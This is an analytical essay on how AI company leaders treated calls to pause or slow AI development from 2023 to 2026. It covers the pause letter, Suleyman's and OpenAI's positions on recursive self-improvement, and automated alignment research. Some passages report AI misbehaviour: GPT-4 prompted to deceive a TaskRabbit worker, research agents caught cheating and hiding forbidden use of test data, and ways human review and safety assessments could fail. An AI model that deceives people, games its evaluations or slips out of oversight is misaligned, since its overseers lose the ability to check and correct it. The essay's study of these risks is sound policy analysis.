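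By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Some of the first were fake, and the institute admitted that people had added names maliciously. The real signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had advised on the text. Hardly any signatories had the authority to stop a training run that the letter covered. Three DeepMind researchers signed, but Hassabis, Altman and Amodei did not. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, a company best known for image generators, was one of the few heads of AI companies who signed. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused because he thought the letter asked for too little.

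### Where the pause should fall

Altman said in April 2023 that he agreed with parts of the letter, but that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Newsio, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders*, 2023). He also denied an earlier version's claim that OpenAI was training GPT-5 (Dixit, *'Lacked technical nuance'*, 2023).

Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, that he thought the letter had the wrong frame (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). He wanted audits, red teaming (having people try to make a model misbehave) and safety standards that a model must pass before training. He asked what would happen after six months: "Do we pause for another six?" He rejected a "calendar-clock pause", but he expected that OpenAI would sometimes find something it did not understand and would need to stop.

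Altman was right that "more powerful than GPT-4" is vague, but the vagueness was fixable and therefore a poor reason to refuse. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that training compute is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover all runs above some threshold. Altman himself told the senators that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models need a license, although he would prefer to go by dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents.

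Altman's objection to a fixed six-month pause is stronger. The letter contained no test for when training could safely resume, and six months might pass without anyone learning much. He would instead pause in response to a sign of danger, but OpenAI would look for the signs and decide what counted as one. This approach also depends on good tests and standards, which the Future of Life Institute wanted companies to write together during the pause. Senator Josh Hawley asked at the hearing whether a pause wouldn't help with that. Christina Montgomery of IBM replied that she wasn't sure how practical a pause would be.

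Altman also told the senators that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months. If so, the pause would have changed little for OpenAI. The main difference is that outsiders would have verified the institute's proposed pause, whereas OpenAI could change its own plans at any time.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who had signed the letter and testified beside Altman, did not defend its central demand either. He said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to stop companies from releasing systems to about 100 million people without outside review, but he was not sure anyone needed to stop training GPT-5.

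### Who would stop, and who would check

Hassabis said that a six-month moratorium "doesn't help". In an interview for *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's (2026) book about him and DeepMind, he asked who besides the signatories would have stopped, and who would have monitored them. He thought a pause would need the whole world to take part, including China.

*Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) includes several similar objections to the pause that other people raised at the time. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it "sort of a collective action problem", meaning that a company might welcome a pause by everyone but would lose by pausing alone. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google to warn about AI, said the research would happen in China if it didn't happen in the United States. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company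 Cohere, called the proposal "not plausibly implementable".

The Future of Life Institute wanted every key developer to pause, not just its signatories, and wanted governments to step in if developers refused. It also argued that very few organizations could train the models covered by the pause, and Altman similarly told senators that few could train leading-edge models. When the institute's letter appeared on LessWrong, one supporter wrote that nobody wanted an unenforced pause. The supporter thought enforcement was feasible because so few developers could do a large training run, but was unsure whether it would still be feasible a year later.

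Hassabis partly agreed. He told Mallaby that there was some hope in having only a few leading developers, who "all know each other". That seems a better argument for trying to coordinate early than for waiting until there are more developers.

His question about monitoring is harder to answer, because the institute asked for a verifiable pause without explaining how anyone would verify it. It did call for governments to track large pools of computing power, but conceded that its governance proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Nobody could have built a reliable inspection system in time for the pause.

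The best reply is that verification and the habit of cooperating both take years to build, so people have to start before they need them. The institute hoped a pause would channel political will into that work. Later events support the point about timing. In July 2026, employees of AI companies were still asking the US government to support the development of tools for pacing AI (Willison, 2026), although a pause in 2023 might not have produced those tools.

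Hassabis also worried about a compute overhang. He imagined a ten-year moratorium during which chips kept improving, until a prodigy in a garage had as much computing power as a data center. The letter called for a pause of "at least" six months, so he could reasonably worry about an extension. But at the recent pace of chip progress, six months adds only about 22 percent to the computing power that a given budget buys. Ten years would add about 54-fold, and a training run that needed 10,000 chips at the start would still cost as much as about 185 of those chips did originally. That would be a large expense for someone working in a garage, although better algorithms would reduce it further.

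A critic on LessWrong thought the pause would mainly hold back OpenAI, because developers with models weaker than GPT-4 could keep training until they caught up. OpenAI would then lose a lead it might later need for safety work. The institute answered that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but this doesn't address rivals in the same country. The critic's argument could explain why OpenAI refused, but not why Hassabis did, since Google was one of the companies trying to catch up.

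### What to do with the time

Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but wrote that pausing in 2023 "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compared slowing down to study their alignment (whether they do what people intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal.

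He is probably right that six months of safety experiments on GPT-4 would have taught researchers much less than six months with a 2026 model. But GPT-4 was more useful to study than the comparison to a bacterium suggests. The institute pointed out in 2023 that OpenAI itself had documented how people could prompt GPT-4 to trick a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep bots out. One prompted deception is thin evidence of how a model behaves without such prompting, but it gave researchers a starting point.

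Much of what the institute wanted didn't depend on studying models. Its list included new regulators, an auditing system, tracking of large computing clusters, and rules on who pays when AI causes harm. Governments can learn to track data centers whether the models inside are weak or strong. Amodei's 2026 plan relies on outside evaluators and checks between countries, and people could have begun designing both in 2023.

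Governments could have done all of this while the companies kept training, which is another gap in the supporters' case. A pause would have helped only by delaying dangerous models a little or getting companies used to stopping when asked.

For the second benefit, the institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Scientists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources), and at the conference they agreed on rules for resuming them safely. The institute argued that stepping back like this can build public trust and then speed a field up. But the biologists were not racing one another to sell a product, so pausing would have been much harder for the AI companies.

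### Musk signs the letter and founds xAI

Musk founded an AI company thirteen days before the date on the letter. A Nevada business filing listed him as a director of X.AI Corporation, founded on March 9, 2023, according to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. He launched it publicly as xAI in July. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of rival Inflection AI, told Fortune (2023) that he looked "a little bit askance" at Musk for signing the pause letter while speeding up his own effort.

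Between the letter and the launch, Musk told a conference in France that he had never expected anyone to agree to the pause, but had wanted to say "for the record" that he thought there should be one. Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, hadn't expected it to stop the companies either. He told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were stuck in a "race to the bottom".

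Musk presented xAI as a safer way to build AI. At the launch, he said he would train its models to be as curious as possible, on the theory that a curious AI would find humanity too interesting to destroy (Fortune, 2023). This is not very reassuring, since scientists are curious about laboratory mice and still kill them in experiments.

OpenAI's lawyer later asked Musk in court why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the pause letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of others had signed, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

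Musk kept to the letter's literal terms. As the blog post *Grok This* pointed out, xAI introduced its first model, Grok, more than seven months after the letter, and it was not more powerful than GPT-4. But Musk gave up nothing by complying, because he had no model near GPT-4 to pause. As a newcomer, he would also have gained from a six-month pause by the leading companies. That may not have been his motive, since he had been warning about AI for years, but it makes his signature weak evidence that he would ever pause development of a leading model of his own.

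### The statement they did sign

On May 30, 2023, two weeks after Altman's Senate testimony, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI, and two co-founders of xAI. The New York Times reported more than 350 signatories in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*.

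Fortune (2023) noted that Altman had criticized the pause letter for lacking nuance but had now signed a 22-word statement with hardly any more nuance. This was not quite inconsistent, because a warning needs less detail than a demand that companies stop work. CAIS wanted the statement to open up discussion and publicize how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Hassabis told Mallaby that he would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits of AI, but he signed because he thought credible people should oppose the idea that there was no risk.

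The sentence was useful for that purpose, but it requires no action and names no event that would trigger any. Altman could have signed it and started training GPT-5 the same day without breaking his word. The sentence also doesn't specify whose priority the risk should be or what anyone should give up to reduce it.

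## Mustafa Suleyman on ruling out recursive self-improvement, 2023 to 2026

Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now ran the startup Inflection AI, signed the statement on extinction risk in May 2023. That September, while promoting *The Coming Wave*, his book about containing AI, he told MIT Technology Review that people shouldn't let an AI "update its own code without you having oversight". He added, "Maybe that should even be a licensed activity", and compared it to handling anthrax or nuclear materials.

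Reporters differed on how strictly Suleyman wanted to restrict recursive self-improvement. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder has a simple solution* (2023) took him to mean that people should rule it out, while Confino (2023), in *AI’s existential threat is a ‘completely bonkers distraction’*, wrote of limiting it. UC Santa Barbara's *Everyone will have their own AI soon*, published ahead of a talk that October, quoted one of his proposed rules as "limited recursive self-improvement", which is closer to Confino's version.

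In the same interview, Suleyman called talk of existential risk "a completely bonkers distraction" from more practical issues such as privacy and bias. This was odd, because he had just signed a warning about extinction. He may have been thinking mostly of tactics. That month he told 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, that talk of superintelligence had put off policymakers, who found it too speculative. But he also said that ten times as many people should be working on misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions).

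### No reason yet to slow down

In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin reminded Suleyman that he had previously told an interviewer that developers might want to slow down once AI was getting close to dangerous, but that he didn't expect this to be necessary for perhaps ten years. Suleyman stood by that. He saw no evidence that AI was on course for runaway self-improvement, and so no reason to slow work on its capabilities. He used ten years to mean only the medium term, because he thought people were bad at such forecasts. He still gave "some kind of existential threat" a nontrivial probability within the decade.

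Suleyman wanted developers to track two capabilities that could make the danger arrive sooner. One was autonomy, where a model sets its own goals and acts on them without human oversight. The other was recursive self-improvement, which he described as models designed to update their own code and retrain themselves. He said Inflection was working on neither and was not trying to build a superintelligence; its chatbot, Pi, didn't even generate code.

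Inflection was nevertheless growing quickly. It had 6,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips training models and expected to have 22,000 by December. Suleyman said it was already training models larger than GPT-4, and he expected to train models 100 times larger than the frontier models of the time within 18 months. Wiblin asked whether this would speed up the race that Suleyman's book warned about. The book had called for "buying time, slowing down, giving space for more work on the answers".

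Suleyman answered that a larger chatbot was not dangerous in itself and that other companies would build such models whether or not he did. He also thought a developer could do more for safety by building models and joining discussions with governments. He said that when the time came to step back from self-improvement and autonomy, "then I will. And we should."

His first answer is reasonable, since a chatbot that can't write code or act on its own is unlikely to improve itself. His second answer, that other companies will build the model anyway, weakens his promise. Those companies will presumably pursue self-improvement anyway too, and Suleyman could give that as a reason to carry on. A license would help because it would also bind his rivals.

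Suleyman treated regulation as fairly urgent, but not a slowdown. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he argued that governments should license powerful AI, and said he would "rather we act too early and slow down some innovation" than delay regulation. He also said that developers would welcome government involvement once models were 100 times larger than the frontier models of the time, a size he forecast Inflection would reach in only 18 months.

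He was also more open than most about scale. He wanted the law to require audits of the size of each company's latest model, and he published Inflection's chip numbers so that outsiders could estimate what it was training. When Wiblin asked about Anthropic's reluctance to be first to train larger models, Suleyman doubted that it was reluctant. He also doubted Altman's claim that OpenAI was not training GPT-5: "Come on. I don't know."

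### Three things the rule could mean

"Ruling out" recursive self-improvement could mean banning AI from working on the code that produces better AI. It could also mean allowing AI to do that work only under human oversight, or limiting how fast capability grows, however developers achieve the growth.

The table compares three cases under each version of the rule. In one, AI agents write most of the code used to train a company's next model, and a person approves each change. Some companies already work in nearly this way. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase.

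| Case | Ban on the method | Human in the loop | Limit on the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents write most of the training code, and a person approves each change | Forbidden | Allowed | Depends on how fast the models improve |
| Agents write the code and approve one another's changes | Forbidden | Forbidden | Depends on how fast the models improve |
| People write all the code but use ten times as much compute | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on how fast the models improve |

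Suleyman's words best fit the human-in-the-loop reading. He objected to an AI updating its code "without you having oversight", and in the first case somebody has oversight. His anthrax comparison also suggests he didn't mean a ban, since laboratories with permission do work with anthrax. He can't have meant a limit on the pace, because he was telling 80,000 Hours that none was needed yet. So he would probably have allowed the company in the example to continue, perhaps with a license.

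Even the ban has a gap, because an agent that writes the training code for the next model leaves itself unchanged, so a company could say that no AI was updating "its own" code. Suleyman's description of models that "retrain themselves" has the same gap. But recursive self-improvement works the same way whether a model improves itself or builds a better successor. A ban would have to cover work on successors, and regulators would then have to decide whether it also covered an AI that fixes a bug in the training code or suggests an experiment.

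Suleyman saw the danger in what developers choose to build. He spoke of models "designed" to update their own code, and told Marketplace in 2023 about what might follow "if you explicitly design an AI to recursively self-improve". Companies have instead approached self-improvement mostly by selling AI that writes software. An AI that is good at ordinary programming can also help program its successor, even if nobody designed it to. Inflection avoided the problem by building a chatbot that didn't code, but a rule against designing self-improving AI would not have stopped a company with a coding assistant.

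### How much a human in the loop would slow things down

Requiring approval limits speed a little, as Altman's 2015 proposal would have done. Suppose an improvement to a model takes 100 days to develop, including 10 days of human review. If agents cut the other 90 days to almost nothing, each improvement would still take 10 days. Progress could then be at most ten times faster than before, unless people reviewed more quickly or did several reviews at once.

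The company would have a strong incentive to shorten the reviews. Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune. If the volume of changes rises eightfold and reviewers work the same hours, a change that used to get a 40-minute review gets five minutes. The company would still comply with the rule because a person would approve every change, but that person would understand much less of what was going into the next model. The company could use AI to help with the reviews, but the reviewer would then be relying on the kind of system they were supposed to oversee.

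The rule would mean little unless it specified what a reviewer must understand and gave the reviewer time to understand it, which would slow progress as a side effect. In November 2026, Amodei instead proposed restricting the method for a fixed time, with a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successor.

### Superintelligence at Microsoft

Suleyman moved to Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI business. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) reported that Microsoft had earlier agreed not to pursue AGI as part of its partnership with OpenAI. This limit was firmer than anything Microsoft's leaders had said about safety because it was in a contract, but its purpose was commercial. Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated the deal in 2025, and on November 6 Suleyman announced a superintelligence team under his leadership.

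Goldman and Kahn (2025) described Microsoft as entering the race in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, a description Suleyman rejected. In his announcement, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that Microsoft would build AI that stays under human control, is usually specific to one domain, and has "real restrictions on autonomy". He told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*).

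The essay explains that self-improvement worries Suleyman because people would have to contain and align a system that keeps improving "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity". A safeguard that contains today's version may not contain the next one. He wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer for how to do this. He also acknowledged a collective action problem, since companies with less safe approaches might be able to move faster.

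His solution was to concentrate on separate domains. Microsoft's medical system had solved 85 percent of a set of very difficult diagnostic cases, while doctors solved about 20 percent. An AI that only diagnoses patients is unlikely to redesign itself. In a shorter article, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he contrasted such systems with one that can "endlessly improve and run away with itself".

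But AI research is also a domain, so a system that was superhuman only at designing and training models would satisfy the preference for domain-specific AI while being the most direct route to recursive self-improvement. The restrictions on autonomy would have to prevent this, and Suleyman did not specify them in the essay. He also did not say whether Microsoft's researchers could use AI to build the company's own models. The first application he listed was an AI companion to help everyone learn and "be productive", which does not seem very domain-specific.

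### The promise to stop developing

In December 2025, Suleyman made his firmest commitment in an interview with Bloomberg (2025). He said Microsoft would not "continue to develop a system that has the potential to run away from us" until it could prove that the system would remain safe. He called containment and alignment "red lines". By then he was defining superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans combined at all tasks, a higher bar than the one in his essay a month earlier. But the promise covers any system that could escape control, whether or not it meets that definition.

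Suleyman's promise is stronger than Hassabis's remark that it might be best to pause in the gray zone, because Suleyman said what Microsoft would do and did not make it conditional on what others do. He also put the burden of proof on the developer, so work on a system stops if nobody can show whether it is safe. The promise covers development as well as release, which matters because a system that can escape control might do so before release.

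The phrase "has the potential" is the weak point, because Microsoft only has to prove a system is safe if someone first decides it could run away, and Suleyman did not say who would decide or by what test. A company eager to continue could conclude that its model was too limited or too closely supervised to run away. In his November essay, he had asked "who makes that assessment?" about whether people would keep control, but did not answer.

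Suleyman told Bloomberg that the warning signs would be systems that set their own goals, improve their own code or act autonomously. He expected these to emerge within five or perhaps ten years, and saw no sign yet that AI was improving itself or operating autonomously. He wanted more audits and more government involvement as such systems approached, and he wanted companies to declare how close they were to building them.

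The third sign needs a clearer definition, because in the same interview he said he was "pretty certain" that people would be able to buy Christmas presents through an autonomous AI agent within a year. Microsoft was already experimenting with such an agent. He said it was quite safe because it always asked permission before its next action, which kept a human in the loop. His warning sign was presumably an agent that acts without asking permission.

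### What changed in conduct

Suleyman's 2023 statements never ruled out training large models, so Inflection's growth did not contradict them. His move to Microsoft did not break his promise to step back from self-improvement when necessary, because he had never specified when that would be. His goals did change, however. In 2023 he defended Inflection partly by saying it was not trying to build a superintelligence, but two years later he was leading a team with "superintelligence" in its name.

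The team was also a serious effort. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that Microsoft planned its own frontier models and that its chief AI scientist, Karén Simonyan, would move to the new work. Suleyman wrote that a cluster of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips was already running. Putting human control ahead of capability could still make Microsoft slower than its rivals. But by November 2025 it was becoming another frontier developer, which makes any agreement to slow down harder to reach.

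On September 14, 2026, Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its AI. According to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026), the 37-page draft is about keeping humans in control of superintelligence and is meant to guide model development from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Suleyman described it as a constitution of sorts for future models.

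The same day, Suleyman said that "now's the time" for the leading companies to coordinate on safety, which would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models were, according to *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026). Two days later, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported his warning that the way Anthropic, a rival, trains Claude could make AI impossible to control.

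Disclosure would help with the question he had left open, because outsiders could judge for themselves whether a system might run away, but how much it helped would depend on what they were allowed to see. Suleyman knows this from Google, where he spent two years helping to set up an outside ethics board. He told 80,000 Hours that its nine members had no legal power to block a technology and depended on what the company chose to show them. The board collapsed within a week of its announcement, after a dispute over one member.

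## 2025: companies set targets for automated AI research and warn about it

Suleyman said in 2023 that AI should not update its own code without oversight. Altman seems to have had similar worries. Nate Silver's 2024 book *On the Edge* reports that Altman called self-improving AI "really scary" and told Silver that OpenAI wasn't pursuing it. A LessWrong post, *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn’t plan to do recursive self improvement*, treated this as a probable misunderstanding, since automating AI research already seemed to be part of OpenAI's plan. One commenter guessed that Altman had ruled out only AI that keeps improving itself without anyone approving each round.

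In 2025 Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both wrote that an early form of self-improvement had begun, and OpenAI set dates for automating AI research. By the end of the year, OpenAI had raised the possibility of slowing down near recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic's chief scientist had called whether to allow such self-improvement perhaps the scariest decision ahead.

### Self-improvement as good news

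In June 2025 Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay about the approach of superintelligence. He wrote that "the takeoff has started", and that perhaps the most important thing about advanced AI was its use in speeding up AI research. He called researchers' use of AI tools to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he conceded that it was not the same as an AI rewriting its own code autonomously.

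Altman imagined "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", which would be 10 or 120 times the normal pace. At those rates, a three-month safety test would span two and a half or 30 years' worth of normal progress. He also expected robots to build more robots, chip factories and data centers, which would loosen the hardware limits he had counted on in 2023 to keep takeoff slow.

He did suggest solving the alignment problem first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. The essay doesn't mention slowing down or discuss what developers should do if research sped up before they had solved alignment.

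Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 30, 2025, that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and that the improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable". He gave no example or measurement, so readers could not tell whether he meant more than engineers using AI to write code. He took this as a sign that superintelligence was in sight and promised to bring a personal version of it to everyone.

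Zuckerberg acknowledged "novel safety concerns" and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to download. Limiting releases would not stop Meta from using a model internally to help build its successor.

### The intern and the researcher

On October 28, 2025, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said on a livestream that OpenAI's internal targets were an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to a viewer's transcript, *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety*, they warned that "we may be completely wrong" about the dates.

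The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported that the intern was meant to speed up human researchers significantly, while the autonomous researcher would run its own projects. Asked when AGI would arrive, Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. He preferred to define the automated researcher and aim for that.

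Outsiders can follow a dated target more easily than progress toward AGI, because company leaders can keep disagreeing about AGI. The targets also made automated AI research an official, well-funded aim of OpenAI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported them together with a $1.4 trillion plan for computing power.

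On the same livestream, a viewer asked about working with other companies on safety. The speaker, apparently Altman, said one could imagine the whole world deciding, before a phase of recursive self-improvement, that "we really need to all carefully study this together". He said OpenAI would welcome that. He described the joint study only as a possibility, while the company had set a target month and year for its automated researcher.

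### OpenAI's sentence on slowing the field

Nine days later, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that safety research could inform global decisions, such as "whether the whole field should slow development to more carefully study these systems" as they came closer to recursive self-improvement.

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI left open whether the field should slow down at all, though people could easily remember it as a call to do so. OpenAI had gone further in February 2023, when it wrote that coordination to slow down would probably be important. The 2025 statement also refers to "the whole field", which leaves OpenAI free to continue for as long as anyone else does.

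The condition, getting "closer" to self-improving systems, might already have been met. OpenAI wrote in the same post that current systems seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". The figure was loose, and the last fifth may well be the hardest, but a company that thinks it is most of the way there can hardly put the question off to the distant future.

OpenAI was firmer about superintelligence, writing that "obviously" nobody should deploy it without being able to align and control it. Suleyman's promise a month later covered development as well as deployment.

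OpenAI expected that ordinary regulation would be of little use if superintelligence arrived very fast, and that companies would probably have to work closely with the executive branches of several governments, including on self-improving AI. OpenAI also wanted the leading developers to agree on safety principles and on ways to reduce racing. It wanted almost no new rules for AI about as capable as that of 2025.

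### Kaplan's decision

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in a Guardian interview in December 2025 that he expected that between 2027 and 2030 humanity would have to decide whether to take the "ultimate risk" of letting AI systems train themselves (Landymore, *Anthropic’s Chief Scientist Says We’re Rapidly Approaching the Moment That Could Doom*). He called it "an extremely high-stakes decision" and "maybe the biggest decision or scariest thing to do". He thought it might lead to enormous scientific and medical benefits, or to a loss of control.

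He worried that people would not be involved. Developers already use large models to train smaller ones, but they choose the models and check the results. "Once no one's involved in the process, you don't really know," he said. People might not even know what the AI systems were doing.

Landymore suspected that such warnings also serve as advertising, because they present AI as immensely powerful. His suspicion is a fair reason not to treat the interview as proof that Anthropic would stop, but it doesn't show that Kaplan was wrong about the risk. Kaplan also acknowledged that AI might stop improving, though he didn't expect it to.

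A bigger problem is that Kaplan described a single decision, when the handover may be gradual. By mid-2026 Anthropic was "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". If a company hands over code first, then experiments, then the choice of experiments, each step looks like a small extension of the last, and Kaplan's decision might never come up for a vote, in the company or anywhere else. He also spoke of a choice for humanity, but a handful of companies own the systems.

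### Can a company aim at automated research and favor slowing near it?

There is a serious argument that it can. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, laid out much of it in 2025, and OpenAI later gave a short version.

1. Once AI speeds up work on capabilities, people alone will probably be too slow to keep the resulting systems safe.
2. An AI that can do AI research can also do safety research, because both involve writing code, training models and running experiments.
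3. AI systems will become good enough to help a great deal with safety before they are able to overpower people.
4. People will be able to tell whether the safety research is sound.
5. Developers will use much of this new labor on safety, and hold capabilities back long enough for it to pay off.

If all five premises hold, a company should build the automated researcher and then slow down to use it. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith calls the stage in the third premise a "sweet spot". A developer that can slow down only briefly benefits more from doing so at that stage than earlier, because many AI researchers would be working alongside people. In 2023, Scott Alexander had considered a similar argument for saving a lead until the end.

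The second premise has some historical support. Pachocki (2026) points out in *An Alien Mind* that advances in safety have tended to come with advances in capability. For example, developers could monitor models by reading their written reasoning only after they had built models that reason in writing.

The third premise is a guess. Carlsmith himself acknowledges that the sweet spot might not exist, or that developers might pass through it too fast to use it. The sweet spot is also a dangerous place to stop, because a system that could transform safety research could probably advance capabilities just as fast.

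The fifth premise is a choice, and the 2025 statements don't describe it well enough. The argument depends on a slowdown, so a company that relies on the argument should be able to describe that slowdown. OpenAI named dates for the automated researcher but didn't say what share of its work would go to safety or at what stage capability work would wait. Carlsmith thinks people who race to the brink while promising to brake at the last second "justifiably invite skepticism".

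Besides safety, OpenAI had a competitive reason for setting the target. In 2026 Pachocki said that it focused its research on RSI because this was "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". A company can compete this way and still want everyone to slow down, but if it is worried about falling behind, it will find it hard to stop in the sweet spot alone.

### Why capabilities may gain first

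The main objection is that automation will help capability research sooner and more than it helps safety research. In a companion essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith describes much capability work as "number-go-up", in which researchers change something, run a benchmark and see whether the score rises. Some safety work is like ordinary experimental science, which people are fairly good at judging. Other safety work is conceptual, closer to philosophy, and people can check it only by thinking hard about it.

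Suppose AI makes capability research and half of safety research ten times faster, but the other half of safety research still needs slow human judgment. A safety project that used to take twelve months would now take 6.6, with six months for the human half and 0.6 for the rest. In that time, capabilities would advance as much as they used to in five and a half years. To keep the old balance between safety and capability research, the company would have to run its capability research at less than a fifth of its possible speed.

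The example makes capability research look faster than it is, since that research also has slow parts, such as waiting for large training runs. Carlsmith adds that developers will struggle to judge AI's work in many fields, so they'll have commercial reasons to solve that problem. He also thinks automated researchers could do the experimental part of safety work first and use it to test ways of checking the conceptual part.

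In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one reader doubted that effort could close the gap. The reader argued that capability research ultimately has objective measures, such as revenue, and that developers can retry failed experiments, while safety depends on fallible human judgment and a bad enough failure might leave no chance to try again.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, develop this objection in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone, they could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. Developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people miss. Some will be mistakes no human would make. For instance, an agent might name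 a file "scheming_test.py" and so tip off the model it is testing.

They also worry about how developers combine evidence. If five independent tests each have a one in ten chance of passing a dangerous model, the chance that all five pass it is one in 100,000. But if copies of the same AI designed all five tests and built the same blind spot into each, that chance could be close to one in ten. The overall assessment could therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands even if nobody made an error in any single test.

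AI agents can already automate some alignment research when success is easy to measure. In an experiment from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents fix ten faults in small models, such as lying under pressure or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, five agents proposed training methods, tried them and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the top-scoring methods also improved the models on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

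The team also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

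This is good evidence for the second premise and for part of the fourth. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because benchmarks for them already existed, so the agents' task was to raise benchmark scores. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to others. The monitoring system also caught cheating in 2.4 percent of the agents' 1,601 runs, including attempts to hide forbidden use of test data. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with questions that have no such benchmark, especially whether a new, more capable model is safe to use, and the experiment does not resolve them.

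A company can set targets for automated AI research and warn about it without contradicting itself only if it is willing to slow capability research sharply once AI does much of the work. If it just gives its safety team the same tools as everyone else, capability research will probably advance faster than safety research.

### Whether OpenAI met the intern target

OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". By its definition, an intern works on clearly specified research problems that people assign and direct, some of which would take an experienced researcher a few days.

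OpenAI set this target, defined it and judged the result. Its published data are consistent with an intern who needs a good deal of supervision. By then its agents were logging more hours than its researchers, but people had to step in on over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's definition, which includes human direction, but these tasks are much shorter than the few days OpenAI mentioned.

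It is harder to tell whether the intern has significantly accelerated research, as OpenAI had intended in 2025. OpenAI reported more code and more experiments, but cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't increase as much. It relied partly on a broad impression among staff that the tools were "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

According to Fortune (2026), the 2028 system would also set its own research questions and need less supervision. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents were still doing very little high-level planning, so the company had not yet handed over much of the work that distinguishes a researcher from an intern. OpenAI still reported "strong progress" toward its March 2028 target, but said in the same post that it did not yet know how to "safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI".

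## Dario Amodei on slowing down versus racing China, 2023 to mid-2026

In 2023 several people who rejected a pause in AI development said that China would carry on regardless. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has emphasized this objection more than any other company leader, and it has been his main reason not to stop. But he has also argued that a big enough lead over China would let democracies slow down for a while before building the most powerful systems.

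Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is a much higher standard than matching the median person, but in January 2026 he thought it might be only one or two years away.

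### Chips first, 2023 to early 2025

In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should secure its AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the models on companies' servers. He wanted the country to maintain its lead and keep the technology away from bad actors. He also asked for testing and auditing of new models but did not recommend a pause.

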